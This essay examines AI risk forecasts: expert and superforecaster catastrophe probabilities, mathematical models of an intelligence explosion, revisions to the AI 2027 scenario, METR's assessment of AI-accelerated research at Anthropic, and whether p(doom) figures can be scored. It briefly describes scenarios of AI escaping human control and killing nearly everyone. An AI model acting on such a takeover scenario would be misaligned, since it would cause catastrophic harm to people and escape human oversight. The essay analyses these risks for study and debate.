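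The panel may still be underestimating progress. It forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

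The ninth wave, a month later, asked about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts for two different futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity:

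| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had put the probability of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without assuming rapid progress. The later panel has different people from more professions, so the difference between the estimates doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The comparison suggests that the choice of experts can affect an estimate as much as four years of news.

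Superforecasters thought smaller disasters were more likely than experts did. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62% and the public 35%. Some panellists expected such disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

In June and July the institute asked the panel about the benefits of AI. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if progress is slow and 79 today. The median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 is 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress, down from about 2.5 million in 2023. Many on the panel doubted that treatments discovered by AI would make much difference to these diseases soon, because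 poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about why new technology takes so long to change the world.

These would be very large gains, but they fall well short of the utopia story. The panel also expected them to have little effect on life satisfaction. In 2025 the world average was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, and no group's median forecast rose above 6.1 in any scenario, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Panellists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the Covid-19 pandemic had changed the average much.

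## Forecasts of a fast takeoff

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought an AI catastrophe much more likely if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Several forecasters have tried to estimate how fast a takeoff would be with equations based on I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines. These equations give a length of time rather than a p(doom), and a fast takeoff could lead to either doom or utopia.

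### Good's argument as arithmetic

Suppose that the first doubling of AI capability takes T months, and that each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before. An endless series of doublings then takes S = T + kT + k²T + … months. When k is below 1, this total is finite. Multiplying the series by k gives the same series without its first term, so kS = S − T, and therefore S = T/(1 − k). Infinitely many doublings then fit into a limited time, which is the purest form of an intelligence explosion. When k is above 1, progress continues but keeps slowing, and there is no explosion.

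The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| k | Second doubling | First ten doublings | Infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.4 months | 39 months | 40 months |
| 0.95 | 11.4 months | 96 months | 240 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 120 months | Never |
| 1.05 | 12.6 months | 151 months | Never |

No real machine can keep doubling its abilities forever, so the last column shows only the time by which the model must have stopped being accurate. The ten-doubling column is more useful, since ten doublings multiply capability about a thousandfold.

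The table also shows why it is hard to tell from experience whether an explosion is coming. Nearly two years in, telling whether k was 0.95 or 1.05 would mean distinguishing a doubling that took 11.4 months from one that took 12.6, and nobody can measure AI capability that precisely. Whether growth appears to accelerate also depends on the measure. If one test score doubles each time another rises by a fixed amount, the first can accelerate while the second does not.

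### What makes k large or small

In a simple model of a fast takeoff, AI systems do all AI research, so doubling their capability doubles the speed of research. If the next doubling requires 1.6 times as much research as the last, it takes 1.6/2 = 0.8 times as long. If it requires 2.5 times as much, it takes 1.25 times as long. An explosion therefore requires research to speed up by more than the remaining problems get harder. Problems usually do get harder, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

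Researchers also need computer chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>. In this model, doubling the labour without adding chips makes research only about 1.46 times as fast. The k of 0.8 in the example then becomes 1.6/1.46, or about 1.1, and the explosion no longer occurs.

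Better algorithms can get around this limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, which has much the same effect as buying more chips. According to Amadori and colleagues, adherents of the dominance doctrine believe AI could also speed up chip design and production. But a chip factory takes years to build and a large model takes months to train, so the later doublings may not get much shorter even if the ideas come quickly.

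Past data do little to settle how much computing power limits AI research. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined four AI companies' spending on researchers and computing power between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their analysis, researchers could fairly easily replace computing power, which makes an intelligence explosion from software alone quite plausible. Another version assumed that useful experiments have to be about as large as the biggest models of the day. In that version researchers could hardly replace computing power at all, which makes such an explosion unlikely.

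There is also no reason for k to stay the same. It could fall as AI takes over more of the research and rise again as the good ideas run out.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a single project might go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or even hours, once its AI became good enough to redesign itself. He pointed out that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same basic structure, yet humans built cities and rockets. He took this as evidence that fairly limited changes to a mind might make a huge difference to what it can do.

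Hanson also expected fast growth. Earlier that year he had estimated that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. He calculated that another change of similar size would make it double every week to every month. But he thought the growth would be widely shared and that no one team could outgrow the rest of the world, because useful innovations are mostly small and numerous, and firms buy them from one another or copy them.

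They disagreed about whether k could fall below 1 inside a single project. The answer affects who ends up with power as well as when. A company six months ahead of its rival is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival if capability doubles every 12 months, but four times as capable if it doubles every three months. If each doubling takes less time than the last, a constant six-month lead grows into a very large gap in capability.

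Later events have partly supported each of them. Leading AI models need vast amounts of computing power, and several companies make models of similar ability, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But Hanson also expected progress to depend on gathering a great deal of specific knowledge, much of it by hand, and general learning methods absorbed that knowledge from text instead. Neither outcome shows what happens when AI does most of the research.

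### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky later had a similar argument with Paul Christiano, who expected AI to transform the economy gradually enough for people to see it coming. In November 2021 they looked for a question that would be answered soon and on which their predictions differed. They settled on whether an AI would, by the end of 2025, reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

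AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, an outcome the forecasting tournament's participants had also thought unlikely. According to comments under Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), a prediction market on the question resolved to "yes" and Christiano confirmed the result.

Bayes' rule shows how much this should change anyone's mind. To update the odds between two views, multiply them by the probability that one view gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave:

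new odds for Yudkowsky = old odds × 0.16/0.08 = old odds × 2

A reader who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, a probability of 67%. A reader who had been 90% confident in Christiano should still be 82% confident in him. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92/0.84). Christiano had offered Yudkowsky the chance to earn more credit by naming a higher figure in advance, but the prediction was ultimately treated as exactly 16%. If Yudkowsky had said 40%, an AI winning gold would have shifted the odds towards him by a factor of five.

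One commenter thought a factor of 1.05 more reasonable than a factor of two, since neither man had studied the question for long, and Christiano largely agreed that observers need not double their trust in Yudkowsky. Christiano also warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields that attract heavy investment, because few people were then spending much on machines that prove theorems. Still, he had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", meaning a sudden one, from 30% to 50%.

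Yudkowsky and Christiano found no clear disagreement that would test their views of takeoff more directly. Yudkowsky named some events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the end of the world was close.

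### Davidson's model and Forethought's estimates

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Joseph Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, published a much more detailed model of takeoff. He measured takeoff as the time between AI being able to do 20% of the economy's mental work and being able to do all of it. In the model, money, chips and better algorithms contribute to progress, and AI helps improve the chips and algorithms as it automates more tasks.

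Davidson's median estimate for going from 20% to full automation was about three years, and he gave roughly a one in four chance that it would take less than a year. The estimate depends heavily on how much harder full automation is than the first 20%, which nobody has measured. In his central case, full automation needed 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. That is about 13 doublings, or one every two or three months on average over three years.

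Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research group in Oxford that studies the transition to advanced AI. In 2025 he and his colleagues asked what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Their central quantity, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. An explosion requires r above 1.

Their r determines k. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the last, but the research goes twice as fast, so k = 2<sup>1/r</sup>/2.

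| | r | k |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Forethought's range | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Central estimate | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| High end | 3.6 | 0.61 |

The range includes both a rapid explosion and progress that slows almost to a halt. The outcome depends just as much on the starting speed. At the central value of k, infinitely many doublings would take about nine years if the first took 12 months, but only about nine months if AI researchers had already cut the first doubling to one month. Forethought assumed an initial speed-up of between twofold and 32-fold.

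Davidson and Tom Houlden combined these guesses in a simulation that also included a limit to how efficient software can become. They estimated that once AI has automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. These probabilities are still subjective, because they depend on ranges that the forecasters chose, and the simulation cannot make those ranges more accurate.

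Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test takeoff models as severely as scientists test climate models, by varying the core assumptions and comparing predictions with results. Climate scientists have long temperature records for this comparison. Nobody has yet seen an AI take over AI research, so for now researchers can check only what a takeoff model predicts about the early stages.

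### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company automates all its coding early in 2027, uses that automation to automate research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending, the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, people slow down and keep control.

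The authors forecast the arrival of automated coding separately from the takeoff after it. They based the first forecast partly on METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete. For the second, they guessed how long human researchers would need to reach each further stage without AI's help, then divided by how much AI would speed up the research. For example, a stage that would take people ten years takes about five months if AI makes research 25 times as fast.

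In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the first half. The forecast had given substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into a finite time, so the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. He showed that even an absurdly short starting task length barely delayed the result, because the extra doublings took up only part of that finite time. He also found that a curve used to illustrate the forecast did not match the one in its code. Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected parts of the model.

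A steeper curve can be reasonable in this case, because an AI that could handle tasks that take more than a few years might be able to handle tasks of any length. But the data don't determine how steep it should be. In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that disagreement over the steepness could lead to "vastly different predictions", and added other methods based on programmers' productivity and company revenue.

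*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, offers a simpler explanation for the recent increase in speed. It reports that the length of tasks AI models could complete had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post attributes the change to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Once that training takes up a sizable share of the computing budget, the share can't keep growing as quickly, so the post predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027.

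Revenue can mislead in a similar way. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. However, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total grew faster even though neither company's growth had sped up.

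Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have moved their takeoff dates both later and earlier. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Stretching the calendar accordingly moved the takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%, and the same calculation then gives a takeoff between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028.

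They also revised their own forecasts. At the end of 2025 Kokotajlo expected an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing all its human programmers, by late 2029. In April 2026 he brought this forward to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), partly because new models were handling longer tasks than expected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, and he now thought an automated coder would need to complete one-year tasks rather than three-year ones. If task length doubles every four months, as he then estimated, the shorter requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

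The forecasters deserve credit for publishing these revisions, with reasons, and for grading themselves in public. But the exact year in a forecast should not carry much weight if the forecast moves by more than a year in a few months.

### How fast Anthropic was improving its models in 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders had mostly indirect evidence about whether AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that each of its engineers contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that the figure still implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though he noted that others at METR disagreed (Kwa 2026).

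Asking staff is not much better. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because it was small and people answer such questions inaccurately. METR had seen this inaccuracy in its own trial in early 2025, when experienced programmers who used AI took 19% longer over their tasks but believed it had made them faster. METR thought it likely that AI was helping programmers more by early 2026, but could not say by how much, partly because the mix of participants had changed.

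METR then looked at the results of the research instead. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

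The main evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster is an index that combines many test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

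METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a sensible reason if the information is as useful as METR's conclusion implies. Two of the redactions matter especially for takeoff, because they cover the evidence that would help most in estimating k. One covers METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speed-up, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR also saw no bottleneck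 or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### From a doubled pace to an explosion

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a doubled pace is more remarkable than it sounds. If better algorithms and more training compute each supplied half of past progress, and only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms requires experiments as well as thought. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace with no extra computing power for experiments takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Under a range of assumptions, Cotra estimates that doubling the total pace takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to perhaps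 ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported a figure of about twelve, though METR's experience with such reports suggests that this is weak support.

Karthik Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. In the model he uses, tripling the speed of software progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if computing power for research stays on its old trend, but only three times as much if that computing power also triples. He calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half in the second case. METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration does not rule out this case, because chips used for experiments are a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, further acceleration depends partly on buying chips, which a company can't do as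 fast as it improves software.

METR measured a change in pace over about a year, which is compatible with very different futures. Suppose that a doubling of capability used to take 12 months and now takes six. If the pace falls back to the old rate, ten more doublings will take ten years. If AI has given research a single lasting boost, they will take five years. If the next doubling takes six months and each one after it takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, they will take about 19 months. Choosing between these forecasts requires a view about what will limit research next.

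One possible limit on the speed of a takeoff is the models' judgement. In METR's 20 November update on publicly available models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. In one test, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies can train a model on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a new direction of research was a good choice. If people still have to make such choices, doubling the models' other abilities will not double the speed of research. This limit may not last, though, since models have overcome many earlier weaknesses.

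Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI-assisted research that produces as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. The company can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one, and continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration. In August, its public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

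On 10 November, in a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the filing does not specify which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. There is a good case for acting on expectations, because test scores show faster research only after it has happened, and Anthropic admitted that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But a reader told that the threshold has been met could easily mistake the forecast for a measurement.

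On the same day, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's estimate to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo had given an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace a company's whole research staff, would exist before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now all expected one in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down.

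| Event in *AI 2027* | Date in the scenario | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes a leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster | Early 2026 | Probably reached, if METR is right about AI's share |
| AI can do all of the company's coding | March 2027 | No company has reported it |
| AI can replace the company's researchers | Summer 2027 | Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2 does not seem close |
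| An insider's warning causes a public outcry | October 2027 | Happened in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned |
| Superintelligence | End of 2027 | No company has reported it |

The early rows fit the scenario well, but they also fit a future in which AI greatly speeds up research until chips or good ideas run short. *AI 2027* and its critics differ mainly over what happens after a company has automated its research, and no company has yet said that it has done so.

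## Why these probabilities cannot be checked

Nobody can check a p(doom) the way they can check the dates in *AI 2027*, most of which will prove right or wrong within a few years. Critics have long suspected that a p(doom) measures little besides the speaker's mood. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest version of this criticism in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can count how often similar events have happened, deduce the probability from an accepted theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI rely on judgement alone, and that nobody can tell whose judgement is good.

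### What the estimates rest on

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. Choosing a slightly different group might change the estimate by a fifth, which an insurer can tolerate. Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, believes that even very unusual events have reference classes. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but a forecaster could treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

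Narayanan and Kapoor accept comparisons with past events as a way to forecast geopolitics, but they think extinction by AI is much less like anything on record. Forecasters have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether people can build superintelligence or whether they would lose control of it.

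The estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison. In an analysis hosted by Open Philanthropy, Freitas Groff (2023) tried various reference classes and ways of combining them, and got starting probabilities for human extinction from AGI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He considers this a non-speculative reason for concern, and it does give people whose figures lie far outside the range, such as Yudkowsky at one end and David Thorstad at the other, some burden to justify them. But the top of the range is nearly 1,700 times the bottom, so it is little help in choosing between 1% and 10%.

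An accepted theory would have to give a probability for a disaster that nobody has seen, as astronomy and physics do for large asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests, combined with some physics, indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a group of estimates that assume an AGI would need about as many computations as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, the estimates concern when AGI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

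Carlsmith's product, the AI Impacts survey, the forecasting tournament and the takeoff models all depend on judgement, though at different points.

| Estimate | What supports it | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's product | The rules of probability | The probability of each of the six premises |
| AI Impacts survey | The number of people who answered | Every answer, with no reasons given |
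| Forecasting tournament | Written arguments, and some participants' records on short-term questions | Every long-range forecast |
| Takeoff models | Equations, and past data on software, spending and task length | Whether the old relationships hold once AI does the research |

Takeoff models come closest to deduction, but they do not estimate the probability of doom. Better models would still require judgement, because a careful forecaster has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model itself cannot be used to estimate that chance. They quote Nick Bostrom's remark that this kind of uncertainty "often dominates" in low-probability, high-consequence risks.

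### Scoring a forecaster's record

Forecasters who cannot show evidence for a number sometimes point to their record instead. A scoring rule turns a record into a grade, and two rules are in wide use:

- The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who said that rain was 80% likely scores −0.22 if it rains and −1.61 if it stays dry, and a score nearer zero is better.
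- The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. The same person scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, and a lower score is better.

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A person who believes that rain is 80% likely can expect an average Brier score of 0.16 for saying 80%, but a worse 0.20 for saying 60% or 100%.

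Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any scoring rule can detect a forecaster who overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows the true probability and states it. G does the same, except that G gives 1% to any event less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that a 95% chance of F outscoring G would require about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and about a trillion under the Brier rule.

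Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G answer different questions, so either one's luck on ordinary events may outweigh the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, that luck affects them equally and cancels out, which makes the comparison much easier. Narayanan and Kapoor do not work out that case, so the calculation below is original.

Let ε stand for G's floor of 0.01. The two give different answers only when the true probability p is below ε. If such an event happens, F does worse than G by ln(ε/p), because F gave it a lower probability. If it doesn't happen, F does better by about ε − p. Weighting each result by how often it occurs, and averaging over all the questions, gives F's average lead per question:

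∫<sub>0</sub><sup>ε</sup> (ε − p) dp − ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>ε</sup> p ln(ε/p) dp = ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4

The variance of the lead measures how much luck can disturb it. Nearly all of it comes from the few rare events that do happen:

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>ε</sup> p [ln(ε/p)]² dp = ε²/4

Over N questions, F's lead averages Nε²/4, with a standard deviation of ε√N/2. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the average lead reaches 1.645 standard deviations:

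Nε²/4 = 1.645 × ε√N/2, so N ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

The figure of 108,000 is slightly too low. Among that many questions, only about five of the events with probabilities below 1% would happen, and the bell curve used to get 1.645 is only a rough fit for so few events. Correcting for this raises the answer to about 140,000. The same bell-curve calculation for the Brier rule gives about 81,000. So roughly 100,000 shared questions could replace a hundred million separate ones. The true reduction is larger, because Narayanan and Kapoor's figures leave out constant factors that would raise them to about two billion and two trillion.

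No person could answer 100,000 questions, and the whole tournament had only 172. But F and G agree on 99% of the 100,000, so almost all the effort of answering them would be wasted. A test made up only of events with true probabilities below 1% would need between 1,000 and 1,500 questions. Cruder mistakes can be detected with fewer. If a forecaster is right to give each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, the probability that none of them happens is less than 5%. If none did happen, that would be good evidence that the forecasts were too high.

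Narayanan and Kapoor therefore exaggerate when they call this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable". An insurer with enough policies could detect it. The lack of a reference class is a more serious obstacle than the arithmetic of scoring, because nobody can assemble 300 unrelated risks of extinction by AI, and a forecaster who is accurate about rare floods may still be wrong about superintelligence.

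Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to choose a figure near the high end of the range they consider plausible. Suppose someone thinks there is a nine in ten chance that the risk is 0.01% and a one in ten chance that it is 10%. A proper scoring rule rewards stating the average, about 1%, which is a hundred times the figure this person thinks most likely. But 1% is also the right figure for anyone who has to act on the same beliefs, so the rule has not inflated the estimate in this example.

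### Why no outcome would settle the matter

Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions is to define the outcome, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is that all humans will die.

Survival, on the other hand, contradicts only a forecast of 100%. Cosmos Institute asks what could show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong, since the person who gave it already thought survival more likely. A single outcome can still favour one forecaster over another, as it did in the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano. If humanity is thriving in 2100, the odds should move by a factor of 19 (0.95/0.05) towards someone who gave doom by that date a 5% chance and away from someone who gave it 95%. Between forecasts of 1% and 10%, the factor is only 1.1 (0.99/0.90). Much of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters is in that lower range,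 so even a century of survival would be very weak evidence for one group over the other.

A warning can also prevent the disaster it describes. If a high p(doom) frightened governments into strict controls and nothing went wrong, critics would call the forecast foolish, its author would call it useful, and both might be right. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader explains why this problem is worse for AI than for other dangers. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth if nobody intervenes, and climate scientists can project emissions without new policies. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no obvious baseline without safety work.

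Even the meaning of doom is unsettled. *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, a post by Benthall (2026), takes its title from a phrase by the researcher Samuel Marks and asks which outcomes could be similarly bad. Benthall divides risk into a hazard, the things exposed to it and their vulnerability, and finds that people who warn about AI often leave all three vague. If someone used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, Benthall would call the virus the hazard, and he wonders why warnings about AI do not lead to more alarm about viruses. Anyone scoring a forecast would have to decide whether those deaths counted as doom from AI.

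The laboratory staff who make these estimates are not a random sample of opinion, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the same of AI researchers in general. They think that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community, and that the forecasting community overlaps with groups already worried about AI. A few election results would expose a shared bias of this kind in election forecasts, but forecasts of extinction have no such results to check them against.

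Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, offers some evidence against part of this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He cites the fourth AI Impacts survey, conducted in 2024, in which over half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics without company ties, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment. This is strong evidence against the charge that the fear comes from companies with something to sell, but it doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's point, which was about AI researchers in general.

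Selection can also work the other way. Timothy Gowers admits that he long resisted reading about extinction risk because he feared it would give him moral duties he did not want. He compares this to his refusal to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could finish it and still eat meat. If many people avoid the subject for similar reasons, those who have not studied it are not a neutral control group. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might underestimate the risk but do not discuss the reasons, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it does not show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

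### The case for giving a number anyway

Most philosophers who treat probability as a degree of belief would say that a one-off event can have a probability, though some critics deny it. Such beliefs can obey strict rules even when nothing repeats. Suppose someone gives doom a 20% chance and its absence a 90% chance. That person should be willing to pay 20p for a ticket worth £1 if doom happens, and 90p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer spends £1.10 to receive £1 and loses 10p whatever happens. Someone whose two probabilities add up to 100% avoids this guaranteed loss.

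Coherence in this sense is a weak test, because a p(doom) of 95% and one of 5% both pass it. Cosmos Institute also cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that people who treat probability as a degree of belief still face the reference class problem. They have to decide whether human extinction caused by AI counts as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or something without precedent, and each description suggests a different probability.

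Alexander's defence, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, is more practical. He asks readers to imagine an expert who reports that a crewed landing on Mars by 2050 is "unlikely". People who would act differently at 5% and at 25% need to know which she means, and a percentage is the shortest way to tell them. He answers the complaint that giving a number implies more knowledge than anyone has by pointing out that 50% is the right answer both for a fair coin and for a coin known to be biased in an unknown direction. The number expresses how likely each outcome is, and listeners can ask separately how much evidence supports it.

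Alexander also describes Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record. When they put the chance of an impeachment at 17%, a trader would do better over time using 17% than any other figure. If critics refuse to call such a figure a probability, he suggests calling it a "shmrobability" and using it in exactly the same way.

This works for Samotsvety because they have answered many similar questions. Cosmos Institute replies that renaming the number does not help with AI extinction, where people treat it as a rough guide when challenged but as a serious input when deciding how to spend money. It argues that they should choose one use, and that a number used as a serious input should meet a higher standard. Alexander concedes that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about impeachments, but still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

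His argument that somebody with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50% is weaker, because the answer depends on how one lists the outcomes. Somebody who listed extinction, disempowerment and neither, with no idea which would happen, would give each a third and so put doom at two-thirds. But as he says, nobody is that ignorant, since everyone knows that the world has survived every previous technology.

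His argument is strongest against people who would rather not give a number. An official who reads the warnings and decides whether to let a laboratory continue is judging whether the risk is small enough to accept. Either decision makes sense only for some probabilities, even if the official never states one. Stating the probability lets other people see the judgement and object to it.

The unreliability of risk estimates is also a problem for arguments against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and a reader asks how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asks whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

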